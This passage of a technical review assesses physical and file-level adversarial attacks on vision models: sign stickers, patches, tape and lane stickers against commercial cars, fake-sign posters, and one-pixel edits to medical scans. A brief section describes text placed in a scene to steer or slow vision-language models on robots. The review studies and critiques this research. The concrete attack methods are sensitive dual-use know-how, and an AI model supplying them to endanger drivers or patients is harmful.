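Woitschek and Schneider (2023), of the car-parts maker ZF, found in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* that attacks were reliable even when the attacker could see only the network's final label. They made the network read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit in 98.2% of tests when they had full knowledge of it, and in 90.6% when they had only the label. They reached 94.8% by training a substitute network on unrelated pictures labelled by the target network, then attacking the substitute.

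All these tests used simulated pictures. For each pattern, Woitschek and Schneider generated 1,000 versions that varied in rotation, perspective, colour, size and background noise, the same kinds of change they had used to design it. They report no tests with prints or photographs. Their result is therefore most comparable to the 75% that Hamon and Junklewitz obtained with matching transformations. It does not conflict with the failures in the laboratory.

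The strongest patterns were also obvious to people. When the researchers limited the patterns to make them less visible, success fell to between 56% and 76%. They then placed a few black rectangles by hand over the areas that the optimised patterns had in common. With the rectangles, the network recognised the stop sign in only 18.9% of tests, almost the same as the 18.1% for the best limited pattern. The optimised pattern produced the chosen wrong label more often (76.4% against 46.9%), but an attacker who only wanted the sign misread would have gained almost nothing by using it instead of the rectangles.

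Results can depend as much on the network as on the test. Many studies of sign attacks use LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two small networks that Eykholt and colleagues attacked with stickers. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained these two designs, a third sign-reading network called CNN-STN, and five general-purpose designs on American and German signs. In digital tests, the general-purpose networks were usually harder to fool.

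For the physical test, they printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three sign-reading networks this way, so their finding about general-purpose networks comes only from image files. The table shows how often each network gave the wrong label that the attack was meant to produce.

| Network | Training signs | Inconspicuous pattern | Visible pattern |
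|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | American | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | American | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | American | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | German | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

The inconspicuous attack on LISA-CNN worked in every frame or in almost none, depending on which country's signs the network was trained on. Testing only the successful case would have made the attack look much more reliable than it was. However, each percentage seems to come from one printed sign filmed in one pass, so chance differences between prints could account for some of the variation. Pavlitska and colleagues write that the attacks on CNN-STN worked in three of four physical cases, but their figures show success in only one.

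The low rates for the German-trained networks do not refute the earlier sticker results. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers with photographs of real signs, whereas Pavlitska and colleagues used only simulated changes.

### Patches seen from a drone

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most complete failure. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, designed patches to make four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN produce false detections on the patch itself and miss nearby objects. They fixed prints up to 1.2 m wide to a Jeep and laid others along its route in the Californian desert. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from about 120 m up, and the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

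The researchers checked in several ways for a simple mistake. The patches still worked when pasted digitally into the desert pictures. Close-up phone photographs of the prints also produced many false detections, while a photograph of a blank wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the patterns. But the patches no longer produced false detections in a phone picture of the Jeep with several of them attached.

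Hartnett and colleagues suspected that the change of scale caused the failure. In a digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size made the attack fail, and the change in the desert was far greater. Their smaller patches were 160 pixels wide, and a 1.2 m print fills 160 pixels only if a frame 1,920 pixels wide shows about 15 m of ground. In the satellite pictures used to make some of the patches, each pixel covered 30 cm of ground, so a 160-pixel patch was equivalent to an object 48 m across.

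The experiment tested a fairly basic attack under hard conditions. Only one patch was designed using any expectation over transformation, which was limited to random resizing, and it did no better than the others. The detectors were also imperfect, and the one trained on satellite pictures had an average precision of 0.05 on unaltered images. The team acknowledge these limits, but their summary that physical attacks are "entirely ineffective" goes further than the evidence.

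A later study, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), had more success, with some printed patches still working in real pictures. A patch around the vehicle was strongest in digital tests, but a patch on the vehicle was generally stronger in physical ones. The paper suggests that changes in viewpoint and small placement errors shift the surrounding patch relative to the vehicle.

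### Why the results disagree

Simulated transformations often differ from real ones in ways that an average hides. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each scene about 305 times on average. They compared the photographs with two simulations. One stretched a flat image of the patch to fit each view, as many designers do. The other placed the patch in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label the attacker wanted.

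| Distance and viewing angle | Photographs | Flat overlay | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All pictures | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The flat overlay's overall success rate is only about six points too high because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. At close range and a steep angle, it predicts success in 60% of pictures, though the real patch almost never worked. The reconstruction is much more accurate there, but it overestimates the attack's success beyond 3 m. Yuan and Zhang's headline figure of 99.30% agreement doesn't show this error either, because it compares only the overall rates.

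They also used reconstructed scenes to test which simulated changes help a designer most. Patches designed with changes in position, size and perspective worked over a much wider range of views. Those designed only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced resolution and colour depth, almost never worked away from the original view.

Studies agree more about the effect of distance than about the effect of light. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers took 540 phone photos of 30 types of printed patch. The patches weakened with distance, as the detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 m. They also weakened in brighter light. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches around the edges of traffic signs also became less effective with distance. But the team printed the signs on A4 paper, so the test distances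 do not apply directly to full-size road signs. A print 21 cm wide at 0.5 m looks as large as a 75 cm sign at 1.8 m.

Selective reporting makes success look more common than it is. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) complain that physical tests are often unsystematic and that many studies show only isolated successes. Yet they left out the figures from their own physical tests against unfamiliar detectors because the results "were not good enough to be reported". An attacker without access to the detector would need those figures most. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches designed against two detectors at once kept working after printing and in real scenes.

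The same recording can give different results depending on how success is defined. Suppose a camera approaches a sign, and the classifier misclassifies it in the first 60 frames and classifies it correctly in the last 40. If each frame is counted separately, the attack has a 60% success rate. If one wrong frame is enough, the attack succeeded, and if only the final classification counts, it failed.

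### What patch tests imply for one pixel

These percentages do not estimate how well a one-pixel attack would work. A plain sticker has no fine pattern to lose when the picture shrinks, so the desert failure does not show that a one-pixel sticker would fail for the same reason.

Sensitivity to position and size is more relevant. Suppose the software cuts out a sign and reduces it to 32 by 32 pixels, and the attack needs a mark 10 pixels from the centre. If the cut-out becomes 10% wider and taller, the mark moves almost one pixel towards the centre and mainly affects a neighbouring pixel.

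Yuan and Zhang's comparison of design methods suggests that a physical one-pixel search should include shifts and changes of size before camera noise. Other teams have repeated one-pixel searches on image files, but the successful reproduction of GRAPHITE's digital results shows that such repetitions are weak evidence of how a print will perform.

### What a physical test should report

Surveys have called for common standards for several years. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) and asked for standard benchmarks and criteria. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) adds that differences in lighting, distance, angle and background prevent fair comparisons even between studies that measure success in the same way.

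One response is to compare attacks in simulation, which makes the comparison repeatable. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) ran over 8,000 tests of 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors under controlled conditions. Such tests cannot reveal effects that the simulation leaves out.

Bagley and colleagues instead control the physical scene by placing a screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure, so they can swap patches without moving anything. They test distances from 2 to 9 m and a range of angles, and compare each patch with a blank screen and with random noise. Some patches still become much stronger or weaker from one distance to the next. Because a screen avoids the problems of printing, a patch meant for paper still needs a separate test.

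The failures and disagreements above suggest what another team would need to know.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Code, trained network and every setting | Missing settings cost Hamon and Junklewitz much of their time |
| Printer, material, printed size and a photograph of the print | Colours change, and a small print shortens the effective distance |
| Exact position of the mark and the likely placement error | A small shift can decide the result |
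| Camera, lens, exposure mode, resizing and width of the target in pixels | Distance alone does not determine how much detail reaches the network |
| Light level, viewing angles and speed | The same patch can improve or worsen in brighter light |
| Results for an unaltered object, a blank patch and a random one | Some errors occur without an attack |
| Number of objects and prints, and the rule for choosing frames | Hundreds of frames can come from one print |
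| The definition of success, with failures and results for each distance and angle | An overall average can hide a complete failure |

Some recent tests meet some of the criteria on this list. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the phone, resolution, frame rate, paper size, patch position and car speed (about 7 km/h). The detector recognised a pedestrian holding blank paper with over 90% confidence, and the researchers tested rival patches under the same conditions. They tested only at close range because they considered errors further away unlikely to endanger anyone.

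A one-pixel test would also need to report the sticker's width in network pixels, its alignment with the pixel grid, and the results for stickers of the same colour and size in random places. It should include the number of signs for which the digital search found no working pixel.

Even when every attempt fails, the number of independent trials determines which success rates can be ruled out. With 95% confidence, 59 failures in a row rule out a success rate above 5%, and 299 rule out a rate above 1%.

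## Tests on commercial cars and complete driving systems

A classifier's error affects a car only if the rest of the driving system acts on it. A detector first has to find the sign in each frame, and a tracker then links the detections across frames. Planning software decides whether to slow down or stop, and a controller works the brakes. Some cars also keep a detected sign in memory after it leaves view. These stages can discard a brief error, but storing a misread sign can also prolong the error.

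A driving system can use other sources of information to override the camera. A digital map may hold the speed limit for a road, and radar can detect a car ahead, although it cannot read a sign.

### Errors in consecutive frames

Suppose a classifier misreads an altered sign in 25% of frames, the rate Huang and colleagues found in their photographs of one-pixel marks, and the car accepts a reading only after three identical ones in a row. If the errors are independent and always give the same wrong label, the chance that all three frames in a given run are misread is 0.25³, or about 1.6%.

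At 30 frames a second, one second of video from the approaching car contains 28 overlapping three-frame runs. The chance that at least one run is wrong in all three frames is about 29%.

Errors from a fixed sticker are correlated, however. Consecutive frames show the sign from almost the same distance and angle and in the same light, so a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If a misread frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance that three given consecutive frames are all misread rises to 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%. In the extreme case, the sticker works throughout one quarter of the approach and nowhere else. The error rate per frame is still 25%, but a long run of errors is certain.

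Errors caused by a mark the size of one network pixel may be less clustered than those caused by a large patch, because the mark's alignment with the pixel grid can change completely between frames.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector would make a car drive past it without stopping. They chose three published attacks: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, extended to detectors; and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, named after their papers' titles, "Seeing isn't Believing" and "Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles".

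The team printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges and fed these rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving system and speed control from OpenPilot, another driving system.

Across five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks hid the sign in 45% of frames on average, and the best hid it in 71%. But the car stopped correctly in all ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h). The attacks worked mainly at long range, while the car only had to detect the sign before coming within braking distance of it, about 15 m at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 m, the YOLOv3 detector found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames.

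The 71% also overstates the best attack's effect. It is an average over all nine distance ranges, and the detector in that test, YOLOv2, never found even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives 66%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks. A sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. For a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given width is therefore proportional to 1/s². Earlier designers gave all widths equal weight, which overrepresented close views. The team corrected this and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time.

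| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs past the stop sign, original attack | Same, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The existing attacks had therefore failed partly because their designers had not considered how a car brakes. The result also depends on the car's settings. With other tracking rules and braking strengths, the original FTE attack made the car run the stop sign in 18% of trials at 35 mph, compared with 98% for the new version. Patterned T-shirts meant to hide pedestrians caused simulated collisions in 47% of trials even without the redesign.

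The simulation probably made hiding a sign too difficult, because it dropped detections at random within each distance range. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six missed frames in a row. If a detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, as in the SIB example, the chance of missing six given frames in a row is less than one in a million. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes six misses in a row more likely. Replaying the recorded detections in their original order would have preserved the clusters.

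### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Much of the same group later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four of these five models: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and do not reveal which is which. They presented the results at NDSS in February 2025.

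The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed RP2, SIB and FTE patterns against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars. They made six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, in bright sunlight, starting about 50 m away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

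| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Does the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors other than those used to design the attacks. The two successful patterns, one RP2 and one SIB, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes. The RP2 paper had reported only 18.9% against detectors not used in its design, so C2 was more vulnerable to that attack than the academic detectors were. FTE failed on all four cars, although its designers had made it work on an unnamed commercial model.

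Three passes are too few to show that a pattern never works. With 95% confidence, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 63%. The team explain that testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session.

They also estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by the five brands, so it assumes that all of a brand's models behave like the one on the list.

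### How sign memory changes the odds

To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed its location. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds.

A car that remembers the signs it detects needs to recognise a sign only once, which makes real signs harder to hide and fake ones easier to create. If an attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, its average success rate is 50%. Against the whole car, however, its success rate is 0% if it hides a sign and 100% if it fakes one.

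The team turned this into two corrected success rates, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which make the car see a sign that is not there:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

Here fᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack works in the i-th of n equal distance ranges, d is the distance from which the detector can normally see the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car takes to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of intervals of length t that the car spends in each range. If an approach has four intervals and the attack works 80% of the time in each, hiding a sign succeeds 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time and faking one succeeds 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% of the time.

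The team printed the three hiding attacks again, filmed them outdoors and recalculated their success rates for speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack | Average per frame, detector known | SysHA, detector known | Average per frame, unfamiliar detectors | SysHA, unfamiliar detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

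SIB also has a version that creates a fake stop sign. Its corrected success rate was 87.6% against a known detector and 64.2% against unfamiliar ones, far above the rates for hiding a sign.

Memory cannot fully explain why the patterns failed on real cars. All six failed on C1, which had no such memory, and both successes were on a car that had it. The low test speed also helped the cars. Covering 50 m takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph, so each car had about six times as long to recognise the sign as it would have had on a normal road.

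The formulas also treat the intervals as independent. If success in one interval makes success in the next more likely, SysHA underestimates the chance of hiding a sign and SysAA overestimates the chance of faking one.

Neither formula covers an attack that changes one sign into another, which is what the one-pixel test on traffic signs attempted. Wang and colleagues explain that the outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign determines what the driver sees; otherwise, the first reading does. The two cases would be very different for a one-pixel sticker, because its size in network pixels changes with distance.

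### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

A much simpler change worked on an older production system. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X. Both had Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware, which included a camera system from Mobileye with its EyeQ3 chip.

The researchers began with four stickers they had designed to fool their own webcam-based classifier. The stickers also made the Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85. The team then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single strip of black tape about 2 inches (5 cm) long was enough. The tape extended the middle bar of the 3, which made the digit look more like an 8.

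The tape is small even by the standards of one-pixel attacks; on a 75 cm sign that fills a 32-pixel input, it would be about two network pixels long. Unlike a pixel chosen by differential evolution, it changes the shape of a digit in a way that a person can understand, and the changed shape remains visible over a range of distances and angles.

When the driver double-tapped a lever to turn on cruise control, the car adopted the misread limit and began to accelerate. McAfee's driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The effect seemed to occur only with the first version of this cruise-control feature. Stumpf (2020) points out in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that cruise control also responds to the car in front, so the tape would not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic.

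Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the vulnerable hardware, which the company used from September 2014 to October 2016. Up to 5.7 million vehicles worldwide may contain an EyeQ3 chip, but he found no similar tests on other makes. McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The attack failed, but the testing was very limited. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced a plan to fix the older system.

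Mobileye replied that the same change could fool human drivers and that the system was meant to assist a driver, according to Arkansas Online. The company added that autonomous vehicles would combine cameras with other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. A map that listed the limit as 35 mph could expose the error. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence in the manuals or on the websites of the brands they tested that sign recognition used anything besides the camera.

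### Stickers on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers three camera attacks on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's computer to study its software, but the physical attacks did not require this access.

The team first targeted the automatic wipers, which used a camera and a neural network to detect rain. They placed a television in the camera's view and displayed scattered black and white pixels (salt-and-pepper noise) on it. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing isolated pixels on a commercial car. The noise hardly raised the network's rain score, and the researchers suspected that the camera could not resolve such fine detail. A coarser texture resembling cells or water turned the wipers on. Tesla objected that no driver would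 encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen.

In the second attack, the researchers tried to hide a lane marking. They succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice them, and concluded that the lane detection was robust against this kind of attack.

Creating a false lane was much easier. The team put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so.

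In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues studied the false lane more closely on the same model with the same hardware and software. A single white sticker 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long was enough for the car to detect a lane, in both bright and dark conditions. Stickers angled 15 or 30 degrees from the direction of travel worked less well than straight ones. In a test at a crossroads, the car swerved 5.1 m off course at an average speed of over 40 km/h and entered the oncoming lane.

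Jing and colleagues argue that a driver would have no time to react, because the swerve took 0.918 seconds. That figure is hard to believe, because moving 5.1 m sideways from a straight course in that time requires a sideways acceleration of at least 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can normally provide. The swerve is still serious, but a driver may have had longer to react.

Tesla confirmed the effect to Jing and colleagues but did not mention any plan to fix it. Neither study tested later software or the newer Hardware 3 computer, so the results do not show whether current Teslas would follow the stickers.

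### Posters that cars read as signs

An attacker can add a false lane or a fake traffic sign for a car to recognise. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fake-sign attack called DiffSign. It uses an image generator to produce a picture that resembles a logo or street art, then adjusts the picture until a detector recognises it as a particular sign.

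The team printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 m away. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3% of frames across different angles, distances and lighting. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night, while the fake 5 km/h speed limit worked in at least 96.6% in all three lighting conditions.

They then drove two commercial cars past the posters ten times in each set-up, clearing the cars' sign memory between passes. One test used the 5 km/h limit and another used a sign warning of children crossing. The false signs appeared on the cars' displays in 97% of passes. This is consistent with the 6.7% success rate for hiding attacks, because a car that stores detected signs can display a false one after only a brief misdetection.

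The commercial test measured what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Three older attacks of this kind never made it stop. The older SIB attack became effective only at about 15 m, too late to influence the simulated car's decision.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, and 41% thought such pictures were likely to appear in daily life. The posters are therefore less suspicious than most earlier designs, but they are far larger than a one-pixel mark.

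### Vision-language models and robots

Some newer driving systems and robots use vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. Attacks on these models use either patterns without readable meaning, as in most of the attacks above, or words that the model reads and acts on, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which belongs to the first group, presents a physical camouflage pattern optimised for changes in viewpoint and size. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares patches against several camera-only driving models in the CARLA simulator. In these tests the model's decisions steer the simulated car, so an error can change what the camera captures next.

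Vision-language models can also help train ordinary sign classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small test of such a defence on a real 35 mph sign. Two printed, bar-shaped patches covered about 19% of the sign, and the team photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m. Four ordinary classifiers were right in 6 of 16 cases without the defence and 12 of 16 with it. The patches were made using other models, so the test does not show how well the defence would work against a patch designed to beat it.

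Attacks that use readable text have produced some of the strongest results on real robots. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that optimises both the wording and appearance of a sign placed in the scene. CHAI succeeded in over 87% of real-world experiments with robots. The same paper cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

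Text can also delay a robot without giving it a false instruction. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make the robot's vision-language model reason longer than necessary. A camera that captures ordinary signs legibly will usually capture these words too, so the attacks avoid the main obstacle for a one-pixel mark. They exploit the model's ability to read, so their success is not evidence that it is sensitive to a single pixel.

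## Single-pixel changes that enter after the lens

An edit made after the camera has processed a picture can keep its exact position and colour, which a mark in the scene rarely does. An intruder could make such an edit in a stored or transmitted file. A sensor fault or deliberate interference with the camera's electronics could produce a similar change.

### Tampering with medical images

Medical scans are a natural target for file tampering because hospitals store them and pass them between networked systems before a classifier analyses them. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects mitosis (cell division), a sign of how fast a tumour is growing, in breast tissue. They cut images from TUPAC16, a competition collection of 500 microscope slides, into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. The ready-made IBM classifier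 gives each square a score from 0 (normal) to 1 (mitosis), and the researchers could see only this score. They attacked only squares that the classifier had labelled correctly and confidently, with scores of at least 0.9 for mitosis and at most 0.1 for normal tissue.

The software ended a search almost immediately whenever the 200 starting candidates all had nearly the same effect, which happened on 30% of the mitosis squares and 99.7% of the normal ones. The paper's success rates exclude these runs. On the other 3,749 mitosis squares, the average score fell from 0.96 to 0.20, and 91% ended below 0.5. If the stopped runs count as failures, the success rate is 64% and the average score after the attack is about 0.41.

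Making normal tissue look like mitosis was much harder. Only 205 of 80,725 searches got past the start. The paper reports that 173 of these (84%) ended above 0.5, but this cannot be true if the median score was 0.31, as it also reports. The 173 may be the number that stayed below 0.5, which would fit the reported mean of 0.36 and standard deviation of 0.15 much better. Either way, the attack worked on at most 0.2% of the normal squares. The researchers suspect that the network recognises mitosis by large dark blobs, which one pixel cannot imitate.

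The paper's abstract describes altering a single pixel of a whole slide, but the experiment altered one pixel in a small square of a slide. A slide contains many such squares, and doctors judge a tumour's growth from the number of dividing cells, so an attacker would usually have to edit many squares to change a patient's result.

The altered pixels were also easy to see. The most common colour was pure yellow, which stands out against pink and purple tissue. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, tried to fix this by making the search

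minimise 0.6 × g + 0.4 × h,

where g is the mitosis score and h is the difference between the new pixel's colour and the average of its eight neighbours. An h of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 is the largest possible difference. For the reverse attack, they replaced g with 1 − g and changed the weights to 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Any colour | Colour close to the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mitosis squares attacked | 5,343 | 1,771 |
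| Share that ended below 0.5 | 64% | 10–20% |
| Normal squares attacked | 80,725 | 2,849 |
| Share that ended above 0.5 | At most 0.2% | 0% |
| Highest score reached on a normal square | 0.86 | 0.43 |

With the colour limit, the median score on the mitosis squares fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. The formula alone does not explain this weak result, because it would still rank a glaring pixel that cut the score to 0.14 (a value of at most 0.48, where lower is better) above a perfectly blended pixel that left the score at 0.94 (a value of 0.56). The search probably missed such glaring pixels because it began with colours within 50 steps of the neighbours' average and ran for at most 20 generations. The result suggests that colours close to the surrounding tissue seldom work. The most successful pixels were brown, and the researchers did not test whether pathologists would notice them.

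### Healthy and diseased pictures

Other medical classifiers show the opposite pattern. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023), Tsai, Lin and Lee attacked ResNet-50 networks using 224-by-224-pixel images. The table shows how often altering one pixel changed the label.

| Pictures | From healthy to diseased | From diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 64% | 0% |
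| Retinal scans | 62% | 0–3% |
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19 and pneumonia) | 21% | 1.5–4% |

Part of the 64% may reflect a poor classifier, since this network recognised only 65% of healthy X-rays before any attack. That cannot explain the retinal result, because the network for those scans recognised all the healthy ones. In another set of X-rays, which can each carry several diagnoses, changing one pixel altered the diagnoses in 85% to 95% of attempts. It removed every diagnosis from 39% of the diseased X-rays. However, the team trained this network without healthy X-rays and counted an attack as a success if it added or removed even one diagnosis.

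These results count against the view that one-pixel attacks are impractical at 224 by 224 pixels. The attack in *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* needed at least 7 to 11 pixels, depending on the dataset. But it starts with a larger perturbation and removes pixels at random, so it could easily miss a single pixel that would fool the model on its own.

Tsai, Lin and Lee interviewed a chest doctor who was concerned only about the software labeling disease as healthy, because a false alarm usually leads to more tests that can correct it. The doctor added that one altered picture may have little effect, since doctors look at several views and at the patient's records. This safeguard is weaker if a hospital uses the classifier to decide which pictures a doctor sees.

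### Why change only one pixel?

In *One-Pixel Attacks Against Medical Imaging*, Sipola and Kokkonen (2021) place the attack between the creation of the image and its analysis. They suggest that an attacker might want to delay a patient's treatment, waste a hospital's resources or damage trust in the health system. To show that criminals are interested in medical data, they cite the blackmail of a Finnish psychotherapy service and 40,000 of its customers. They provide a framework for finding the pixel but assume that the attacker can already alter the files.

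Someone with that access can usually change far more than one pixel. On pink tissue with a colour of (180, 100, 150), changing one pixel to pure yellow has an L2 size of about 228 steps. Changing every value in a 64-by-64 picture by two steps has almost the same L2 size, 222, and nobody would see it. Attacks that spread small changes across the whole picture are generally much more effective, as Dziugaite and colleagues' one-step changes to ImageNet photographs showed. The intruder could also swap two patients' scans or edit the diagnosis in the record.

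The best argument for changing a single pixel is that the change might get past a person or a file check. A doctor could recognise a swapped scan but overlook one odd dot, or take it for a fault. Software that compares two copies by their overall similarity might also ignore the change. But a faint change to the whole picture would be at least as hard for a person to see, and an exact file check would catch both. Sipola and Kokkonen mention one such check, proposed by Finlayson and colleagues, which gives each image a hash, a short code calculated from the file that even a one-pixel edit would almost certainly change. The hospital would have to calculate the hash before an intruder could reach the image, and store it where the intruder could not replace it.

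A one-pixel attack therefore makes most sense for an attacker who can write only a few bytes, or who must get past a check that counts altered pixels. None of these medical experiments involved either restriction.

The attacker also needs a way to test candidates. The successful searches on mitosis squares averaged 44 generations of 200 candidates, or about 8,800 queries each. IBM's classifier is public, so an intruder could run these queries on another computer. A hospital's private classifier would be harder to attack this way, especially if it showed only a label.

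### Faulty sensor pixels

Tsai, Lin and Lee suggest that a broken instrument or a processing mistake could produce a one-pixel adversarial example without an attacker. Their success rates do not measure how likely this is, because their program could try up to 10,000 edits on each picture and needed only a few to work, whereas a fault puts one colour in one place.

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, measured the effect of random faults more directly. They set one to five randomly chosen pixels to white ("hot"), black ("dead") or a random colour ("stuck"), and repeated each test 25 times. On CIFAR-10, two faulty pixels lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points from 86.9%, and five hot pixels by about 6. The effect was much larger on MNIST's handwritten digits, where two faulty pixels lowered accuracy by up to 19 points and five hot pixels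 by about 45. Most of each MNIST picture is black, so a white dot stands out and a dead pixel usually changes nothing.

On CIFAR-10, a random faulty pixel caused errors in roughly 1% of the pictures that had been labelled correctly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 100 attempts on a picture would succeed 63% of the time, which is not far from the 50% that Su and colleagues reached with random edits on one network. A random pixel fault that rarely causes an error can therefore still give an attacker with many attempts a good chance of success.

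The abandoned searches on normal breast tissue also tested random pixels. Each search began with 200 random edits, about 16 million across all searches, and these changed the score by only 0.001 on average. A random pixel fault would very rarely make this classifier mistake normal tissue for cancer.

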